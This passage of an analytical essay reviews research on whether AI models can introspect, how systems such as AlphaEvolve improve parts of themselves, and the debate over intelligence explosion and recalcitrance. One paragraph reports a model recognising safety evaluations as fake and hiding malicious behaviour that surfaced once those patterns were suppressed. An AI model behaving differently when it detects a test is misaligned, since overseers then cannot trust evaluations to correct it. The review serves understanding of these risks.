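A model that could open both files would therefore have its complete text but very little legible code. Zhang and colleagues argue that Kleene's theorem applies directly to the scaffolding, but that self-reference over the weights can only be approximate because weights are continuous quantities and small errors build up. This is wrong for a digital computer, which stores each weight as a fixed string of bits and can copy it exactly. Their stronger point is that the weights are far too large for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Even at one token per weight, the 405 billion weights would fill a million-token window 405,000 times. An agent could still write programs to search or alter the file piece by piece, but it would need to know what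 to look for.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model might know how it works without reading its weights, much as people can sometimes describe how they solved a problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's account of its method with the mechanism they found inside it. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They built a partial copy that replaced the model's neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features led to an answer, and tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

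When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Put simply, the answer is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, which is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. But when they traced the features behind its answer in that same conversation, they found the same two paths.

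Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add through whatever adjustments to its weights reduced its errors.

If a system relied on its own explanation when it tried to repair its arithmetic, this difference would make it look for the fault in the wrong place. Under the school method, forgetting to carry gives 85, and this mistake can't happen in sums that need no carrying. Under the simplified version of the method that the researchers found, the answer is wrong whenever the rough estimate is off by more than 5, whether or not the sum involves a carry.

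This is one example from one model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong. Tracing features gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### Planting a concept in a model

A model's self-report may also be correct only by chance, because the model is imitating what people write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether reports depend on what is happening inside a model by changing its internal state and checking whether the report changed. He first released the results in 2025.

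The experiments manipulate activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. This left a pattern that represented the word. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

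He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. When he injected nothing, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

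The injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model usually answered "no", so they weren't simply making it say yes. Random patterns had less effect than concepts, and the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were injected at a much greater strength.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections made it talk about the injected concept without reporting anything odd. It also did worse when it wasn't told about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

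These results are good evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states, but much weaker evidence that a system has the knowledge it needs to improve itself. That would require explaining how a calculation works or why it fails, whereas the system in these tests named one strong, artificial pattern in a fifth of trials.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

Several later studies found that models are better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

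Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content of the injection, we would expect its mistakes to be related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that they guess correctly only because the injection also makes them more likely to say the right word. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, finds an even wider gap between reporting an injected concept and naming it. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials.

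Even the evidence that models can detect injected thoughts is open to doubt. At one layer and injection strength where Qwen seemed to detect them well, its output also included the claim, in 29% of trials, that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still find a real effect at that setting, because Qwen's output reported an injected thought more often than it included such false claims.

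In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injection into their activations from an unusual prompt. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both seemed to detect injections, but they often reported one in this condition too. When given a third answer option, for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. Their success may therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

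Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task in which models had to predict facts about their own activations. The task sorted factual questions into three groups, according to how strongly the model favoured its stored knowledge over a false statement in the prompt. Gemma-3-27B predicted the group correctly 48% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. A simple classifier did better, at 57%, even though it saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's workings. The researchers conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the capacity for it.

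Models may also detect more than they report. On trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied any injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as in uninjected trials, but later layers suppressed the signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which disabling the internal patterns behind refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In the study's own tests, Llama-70B was 75.2% accurate without background material about introspection and 37.9% accurate with it. We therefore can't infer much from a single detection rate about what a model could report under other conditions.

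### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model has a special source of self-knowledge only if it can judge itself more accurately than an outsider with the same information can. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this test to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature was high or low, and other models judged the same sentence. According to Zhang and colleagues, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. They report a similar result from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), in which 21 models showed no special access to their own knowledge of grammar.

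But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes an experiment with the opposite result. A model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted it better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that the first model could have done this by simulating its own response to each situation. Any program with its own text can predict its behaviour by running itself, without an explanation of how it works. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

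### The part of a model that it can put into words

Some of the conflict may arise because models can report some of their internal states but not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model could put into words. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activations that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to say it immediately or later. They call the space of combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

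Some steps in a model's reasoning never appear in its output. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They then split the full internal pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. In one test, the model thought of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the rest was swapped at equal strength. The 6–7% figure describes the patterns for single concepts, so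 it doesn't measure how much of its workings a model can report or how much of its computation the researchers can explain.

Automatic skills seem to bypass this space. In one test, the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width, although a count of the characters appeared in the J-space only when a question required it. Changing that count altered the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke lines.

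Anthropic reports that in a broader test, when researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex forms of reasoning. So a model may be able to report some steps of deliberate reasoning but little about its routine skills. This could explain the false account of addition, but the evidence is indirect. In the swap experiments, number words gave poor results, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the method captures them badly. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that their method is approximate and mostly limited to concepts that fit in a single token.

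### Training models to interpret models

Graziano and de Lucena (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a small adapter that converts a language model's internal patterns into a form the model can describe, leaving the model itself unchanged. With the adapter, the model's first answer identified a pattern's topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% without training. Its labels for internal features scored 70% on a test of accuracy, while the labels used to train the adapter scored 50%. Most of the improvement came from adding the same set of numbers to every pattern, which suggests that the model could already interpret much of the information once it was in a suitable form.

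*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so better than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones. However, the training changes the model, so strictly speaking it explains an earlier version of itself. A system that kept rewriting itself would face this problem after every change, though an explanation of a similar earlier version may still be useful.

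Zhang and colleagues describe the abilities of current models as "quasi-introspection", by which they mean fragmentary and approximate self-knowledge. They judge that models know their own abilities only partly, predict their own behaviour poorly and detect their own errors unreliably. This is a fair summary of the evidence, although the studies mostly use models that are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues also describe self-modification as shallow and quick to level off, but limited self-knowledge does not mean that self-improvement must soon stall. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffolding over 80 rounds without an explanation of its model's weights.

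### Improvement that needs no explanation

Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of brains. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, similarly improves a network's weights without using any explanation of what they do. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

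Suppose a network with one weight, w, has to turn the input 2 into the output 6. Its output is 2w and its error is (2w − 6)². If w is 1, the error is 16 and the slope of the error is −16, so increasing w reduces the error. Increasing w by 1.6, a tenth of the slope's size, brings it to 2.6 and cuts the error to 0.64. The same calculation works for billions of weights at once. The calculation uses exact information about how each weight affects the error, but doesn't require an explanation of what the weight is for.

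AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied a related approach to code. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write an automatic test. Gemini language models propose changes, the system tests them, and successful versions serve as examples for further proposals. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, another routine that language models rely on, by up to 32.5%. A rule it found for assigning jobs to computers recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

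AlphaEvolve thus improved part of the process that produces the models it depends on, but this feedback loop was weak. The 23% speed-up saved only 1% of the training time, so the routine probably accounted for about 5% of that time, and even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. Faster training makes the next model cheaper or quicker to produce, but doesn't by itself make it more capable.

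The three parts of a present-day system change in different ways:

| Part | Can people read it? | Example of a change | Basis for accepting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Yes | The Darwin Gödel Machine added better tools for editing files | Scores on programming tasks |
| Training code | Yes | AlphaEvolve sped up matrix multiplication | Correct results and running time |
| Weights | Mostly not | Gradient descent adjusted them during training | Error on training examples |

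Unlike evolution, which makes changes blindly, AlphaEvolve used language models that could read the code they were changing and apply what they had learned about programming. They did not need an explanation of their own weights to do this. A system can therefore use ordinary engineering knowledge to improve the parts of itself it can understand, and leave the rest to training. This is a strong argument against the claim that self-improvement requires complete self-understanding, but it doesn't show how far such improvements can go.

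### What a lack of understanding costs

Changing a part without knowing everything it does can have side effects. The feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for the last digits of 36 + 59 also became active in lists of scientific references. For a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to predict 1995 as the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Someone who altered the feature and tested only arithmetic problems would have missed this, and wider testing would have caught it only if it happened to include references.

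Trial and error also takes more tests than a search guided by an explanation. Suppose one proposed change in 1,000 is useful. If each test takes a minute, as it might for a small piece of code, 1,000 tests take about 17 hours. If each test requires a week-long training run, 1,000 tests in a row take 19 years. An explanation that narrowed the choice to ten candidates would reduce this to ten weeks. AlphaEvolve's method is therefore much better suited to improving a routine that a computer can time quickly than to finding a new way of training a large model.

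Understanding can also suggest improvements that blind search might take a long time to find. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks partly in terms of what it might say later, training it to say certain things later should change how it thinks now. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new J-space patterns largely reversed the improvement. People discovered and used this connection, but a model with good enough interpretability tools might do the same.

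Without an explanation of how a successor works, the main evidence about its future behaviour is how it behaved in tests. That evidence is weaker if the successor behaves differently when it recognises a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's J-space during safety evaluations. Suppressing these patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. An approval check based only on the original test results would have passed the model.

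## Resistance to improvement and the case that it is low

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve improved parts of themselves without a full explanation of how they worked. How far that kind of improvement can go, and how fast, depends largely on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to find. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the question as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

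Optimization power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project that built it and the rest of the world. At first people supply nearly all of it. The system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover when it begins to supply more than everyone else combined. After that, each gain in its intelligence adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

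None of these quantities has agreed units, and Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until someone supplies them.

### Bostrom's case

Most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance near the human level don't require a system to understand its own code. The simplest is that a program with human-level ability could run on more or faster computers. If it started on an ordinary PC, he estimated that a million dollars would scale it up by a factor of thousands. Another reason is that a system could gain knowledge quickly by reading. Bostrom imagines one that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed. It could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks, even if nobody knew how to improve its algorithms.

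He is less sure about the algorithms themselves. Recalcitrance could be very low if one missing insight had held up the whole field. It could also fall suddenly in a system that has two ways of solving problems and uses whichever works better. Suppose a specialised method scores 50 on some test, while a general method starts at 10 and gains 5 points a month. For eight months the system's score stays at 50, so the system seems to resist improvement. Then the general method overtakes the specialised one and the score rises by 5 points a month, although the programmers are doing the same work as before.

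Bostrom qualifies the case that recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, is low. He notes that people often make the easiest improvements first, which raises recalcitrance. In emulated human brains, he expects it to rise again after quick early gains. The first human-level machine might also need a supercomputer too expensive to scale up. He says the shape of the recalcitrance curve is not well known. He considers a transition lasting minutes to years more likely than one lasting decades, but does not rule out the latter.

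Even sympathetic readers doubted this chapter. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for a LessWrong reading group, calls the argument for a fast transition one of the most controversial in the book, and the summary's author doubts the argument holds. A commenter there objects that unused stocks of hardware and text can help only once, and have probably been used up already. The objection looks right for text, because language models got much of their ability by learning from a large part of the public internet, and a later model can't gain the same advantage by reading it. It is less clear for hardware, because developers keep building more. The commenter concludes that the case for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power.

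### How much depends on recalcitrance

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the equation is. Suppose a system supplies all its own optimization power, in proportion to its intelligence I, and I starts at 1. If recalcitrance is I^p, then as the system improves, recalcitrance stays constant when p is 0, rises when p is positive, and falls when p is negative.

| p | Recalcitrance as intelligence doubles | Intelligence after 10 units of time | Each doubling, compared with the last |
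|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves | Infinite at time 1 | Takes half as long |
| 0 | Stays the same | About 22,026 | Takes the same time |
| 0.5 | Rises by about 41% | 36 | Takes about 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Doubles | 11 | Takes twice as long |
| 2 | Quadruples | About 4.6 | Takes four times as long |

No real system becomes infinitely intelligent, so the assumption in the first row must fail before time 1. The time units are arbitrary and could be days or decades.

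The scale for intelligence is arbitrary too. In the row where p is 1, I grows steadily from 1 to 11. If the same system were measured by 2^I instead, its score would go from 2 to 2,048, doubling with every unit of time. Recalcitrance would then count as constant, though the machine is the same. A claim that recalcitrance rises or falls therefore means little unless it specifies how intelligence is measured.

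In Bostrom's worked example, constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to fall in proportion to 1/I. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals everyone else's. From there, capacity doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The other two rows below change only what happens to recalcitrance after the crossover.

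| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling in proportion to 1/I | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes roughly a year in all three cases, so someone who had seen only that doubling could easily misjudge which case applied. Whether the result is an explosion or two thousand years of slow progress depends almost entirely on what happens afterward, and nobody has data on that period.

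### Benthall's limits on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that recalcitrance will be too high for an explosion. He first changes Bostrom's equation so that recalcitrance rises with intelligence:

rate of change = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

The numerator is optimization power, where b is outside help, and the denominator is recalcitrance. As I grows, b and d matter less and the rate approaches a/c. For example, if a, b and c are 1 and d is 3, the rate is 0.5 when I is 1 and about 0.98 when I is 99. Growth ends up linear, and Benthall concludes there would be no explosion.

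The mathematics is right, but the result depends on the assumption that recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power. If recalcitrance rose only with the square root of intelligence, as in the row where p is 0.5, growth would keep speeding up in absolute terms. Even with linear growth, a system could quickly far surpass human intelligence if a/c is large.

Benthall incorrectly writes that Bostrom does not mention the possibility that recalcitrance increases with intelligence. Bostrom mentions it several times in the same chapter, and adds that a fast transition could happen even with moderately rising recalcitrance if optimization power grew quickly enough. However, he does calculations only for constant and falling recalcitrance.

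In the more original part of his paper, Benthall argues that becoming more intelligent in any field partly means predicting it better, so if prediction is hard enough to improve, an AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion by itself. He models a predictor that starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It can improve its predictions in four ways.

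| Route | Limit that Benthall finds | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: follow Bayes' rule more exactly | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed: calculate faster | The top speed of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior: start from better assumptions | The true prior | Infinite, because the system can't alter it intelligently |
| Data: get better evidence | None | Unknown, because it depends on the environment |

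A system may be far below the limit on accuracy. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A predictor that doesn't account for how rare the disease is might estimate 90%. The limit on accuracy doesn't prevent it from correcting that error, which would be a large improvement.

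The same problem applies to speed, because a better method can make a program far faster on the same hardware, as the switch to merge sort illustrates. Such gains end only when the program's method is close to the best possible, and Benthall does not estimate how close a human-level AI would be.

Benthall's claim about priors is nearly true by definition. He counts anything the system learns from evidence as data, so the prior is only what the system was given at the start. In practice, a system that has seen a thousand coins from one mint can use them to choose better starting assumptions for the next coin. Benthall could classify that as an improvement from data, but data is the one route whose recalcitrance he calls unknown.

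His argument is therefore strongest for data, since useful facts about the outside world may get harder to find. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, also called *Don't Fear the Reaper*, observes that an AI with internet access would start with far more data than it could read in any reasonable time.

The main objection in that discussion is that Benthall confuses the claim that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which most people on both sides accept, with the claim that it will stop near human level, which doesn't follow. Another reader points out that, for Benthall's argument to hold, recalcitrance would have to rise at least linearly with intelligence in the range that matters, and that Benthall offers little support for this. That condition matches the case where p is 1, if the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence.

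One reply partly supports Benthall. It compares mould in a fridge with a nuclear explosion. Both grow exponentially at first and then level off, but they differ in scale. General arguments about curves can't predict the scale, and doing so for an AI would require details of its design and hardware.

Benthall says his argument is not decisive, but he still thinks people worried about AI should turn their attention to access to data and computing hardware. The paper's subtitle describes it as a refutation of Bostrom, which overstates what the argument shows.

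### Small insights and specialist suppliers

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that capability comes mostly from many small insights spread across many people and firms, and only rarely from one big discovery. If each insight makes a system 0.1% better, doubling its ability takes nearly 700 of them. A single AI working on itself would have to find insights faster than the rest of the world, which would also be finding and sharing them.

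This is a good argument against Bostrom's scenario of one missing insight, but a weaker one against fast growth in general, because many copies of a program could look for small insights at the same time. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved through a series of modest changes to their tools and working methods.

Yudkowsky's preferred counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. He discusses it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). Like AlphaZero, the program learned by playing against itself. Its design was much simpler than its predecessor's, and it took three days to surpass everything people had learned about the game. So a few general ideas can sometimes replace a large stock of specialised knowledge. But Go has exact rules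 and a clear winner, and people designed the program, so it is poor evidence about a field like AI research.

J. Storrs Hall doubted that an AI should spend time on self-improvement. In Yampolskiy's summary, an AI would do better to earn money from useful work and buy improved hardware or software, because it could not compete with a specialist such as Intel.

Suppose a day's earnings buy enough hardware to make the system 1% more capable, whereas a day spent on its own code makes it 0.1% more capable. Hall's advice is then clearly right, but the system still doubles its capability in about 70 days if it keeps reinvesting and prices and returns stay the same. Trade therefore changes where the improvements come from but doesn't necessarily slow them down.

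Prices would probably not stay the same. Bostrom expects the cost of computing power to rise if digital minds use a growing share of the supply, and new chip factories take years to build. Hall's argument also depends on the specialists staying ahead. If the AI became better than anyone else at designing AI systems, nobody could sell it a better design.

### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

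François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, goes further than Hall. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length, he claims that intelligence belongs to a brain, body, upbringing, tools and culture together. Improving only the brain would then do little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does little for a factory's output.

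Part of Chollet's case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns average performance over all possible problems. Suppose a coin has come up heads twice and every sequence of three flips is equally likely. A rule that predicts heads next will be right half the time, and so will one that predicts tails. Over all possible sequences, no predictor beats guessing, and he concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

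The theorem gives every possible sequence equal weight, and the actual world is much more orderly than that. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. The rule learns the bias of almost any coin, whether it comes up heads 73% of the time or 7%, and does little worse than guessing if the coin is fair. A rule that always answers 73% works for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule is more general in a useful sense, and a person who notices that heads and tails alternate is more general still. This answers the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't show that a system can become more general quickly.

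Chollet also argues that if a better brain were enough to give someone extraordinary power over their circumstances, people with extremely high IQs would have that power, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are too alike for this to be a fair test. A complex ability that needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, would appear in only about one person in a thousand, so it would be unlikely to evolve. Even a genius therefore has much the same mental equipment as everyone else. Similarly, nobody could have inferred that humans would never reach the Moon from the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket.

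Chollet's claims about civilisation are harder to dismiss. He says that people design AI with books, computers and institutions, so brains were never the main bottleneck. He also says that science has advanced only linearly despite an enormous increase in resources. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science. He blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single AI, but he offers no evidence for this in the reply.

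He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their experiments still ran on ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. For that to happen, the work that can't be accelerated would have to take up only about 2% of their time. If waiting for experiments took half the time, even infinitely fast thinking would at most double the rate of progress. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Chollet depends on the size of this fraction, which neither of them measured.

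Chollet also overstates his case when he says that no complex real system grows in proportion to its own size. As MIRI points out in its reply, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. But this example doesn't help Yudkowsky very much, because an economy that grows by 3% a year takes more than two decades to double, and an intelligence explosion has to be far faster.

### Whether the growth would last

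In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to state precisely what an intelligence explosion requires. His argument relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 100 generations of 10% gains, the latest machine would be nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the first designer.

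A small departure from the thesis can stop this. If each generation's percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), the machines never exceed about 2.7 times the first designer's intelligence.

Chalmers considered several kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles include diminishing returns and an upper limit on intelligence. A correlation obstacle, as Yampolskiy describes it, would arise if the ability to design better software did not correlate with any interesting property we would like to amplify. Other obstacles, such as a lack of motivation, a shortage of resources or deliberate prevention by people, may keep machines from using their capacities.

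In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that Chalmers gives very little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing, whose abilities differed only slightly from an average person's, helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Both criticisms are fair. They leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false.

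Thorstad's general objection is that defenders of an intelligence explosion need fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, but argue only for its beginning. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Fast growth also tends to slow down. He cites a 1960 model that fitted past world population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026.

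Thorstad applies the same test to Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance. He finds it plausible that more hardware, more reading and better brain emulations would bring improvements, but sees no reason to think these would continue for long enough. The missing insight and the sudden switch between two methods are also possible, but he thinks citing them only restates the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

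Thorstad's sharpest criticism concerns the 18-month example. Bostrom modelled it on the past growth of computing power, but chip makers sustained that growth only by putting in far more research effort, so the history gives no reason to think that recalcitrance was falling. Bostrom acknowledges in his endnotes that inputs had risen, but suggests that an 18-month doubling per unit of input may still be about right once software improvements are included. He gives no figures. If recalcitrance had instead stayed constant, the thousandfold increase in his example would take 13 years.

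Some of Thorstad's evidence depends on how he measures intelligence. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. Performance in chess and Go is measured by Elo rating, which is designed so that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 and a 1,200-point lead means about 1,000 to 1. A linear rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown that either scale measures intelligence, and whether the same history looks linear or exponential depends on which one is used.

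Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole system. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be made faster and the rest can't, the program can never become more than ten times as fast. A commenter in the discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* instead assumes that gains multiply. He counts about thirty ways for an AI to improve, from hardware to goals, and supposes that each levels off after a fivefold gain, for a total gain of about 10^21. But gains multiply only when they act on the same work. If a job has thirty equal stages and each becomes five times as fast, the whole job becomes only five times as fast.

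Growth may accelerate even if recalcitrance rises, because optimization power may rise faster than intelligence. Suppose that a system twice as intelligent also earns enough to run twice as many copies of itself, and that the copies work together without loss. Its optimization power is then proportional to I². If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth is exponential instead of linear. If recalcitrance rises more slowly, growth is explosive again. People can't combine their efforts so efficiently, and Thorstad's bottlenecks would also reduce the benefit of extra copies. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. His case against machines thousands of times more intelligent than people is therefore much stronger than his case against machines several times better at AI research.

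Yudkowsky's fullest treatment of these questions is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It asks what returns a system gets from reinvesting its intelligence in greater size, speed or ability. Yampolskiy reports that it distinguishes three increasingly steep outcomes, called fizzle, combust and explode. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that n units of effort yield a gain of only log n, so the next round yields log(log n), and so on. With logarithms to base 2 and a million units of effort, the first five rounds bring gains of about 20, 4.3, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1. This case is a fizzle, since the four rounds of reinvestment add less than 8 to the original 20.

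Yudkowsky cites evolution as evidence that real returns are better than this. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so natural selection should favour it only if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for several million years, and he infers that the marginal returns to brain size were increasing, presumably because the neural "software" was improving as well.

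This is some evidence that recalcitrance doesn't rise sharply just below the human level. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, and the benefits of a large brain may have grown for other reasons. One reader of Benthall's paper suggests that humans differ so much from chimpanzees mainly because people can use the ideas of their contemporaries and ancestors. If that is right, much of the advantage came from shared knowledge rather than better brains, and today's AI systems have already absorbed a lot of that knowledge.

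## Diminishing returns in research and in AI development

No theorem requires each improvement to be harder to find than the last. On the list of 1,000 numbers with the smallest at the end, stopping each pass one place earlier than the one before halved the sorting program's comparisons. Switching to merge sort then cut them by a factor of about 55, so the larger gain came later. Little is left to gain after that, because merge sort already uses close to the fewest comparisons possible. In other problems, the large gains might come early, late or at even intervals. We therefore have to measure whether research in a field gets harder, and how fast.

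### The rising cost of Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats economic growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. The effective number is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. The paper's best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace for decades, but by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 18, or about 7% a year.

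Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* presents their results alongside complementary evidence from other papers.

These findings count against the idea that a fixed team can keep improving a technology by the same percentage every year. They don't settle whether a technology that does its own research could. Chip makers had to hire more researchers, but better AI software could add researchers by letting the same computers run more copies of it. The outcome would then depend on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

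### Returns above and below one

Economists who study software often express this comparison as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same ability with half the computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, so each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes about 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.38 times as much research. The number of researchers again doubles, so the work takes about 1.19 times as long.

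The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 9.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 4th | 8.5 months | 12 months | 20.2 months |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
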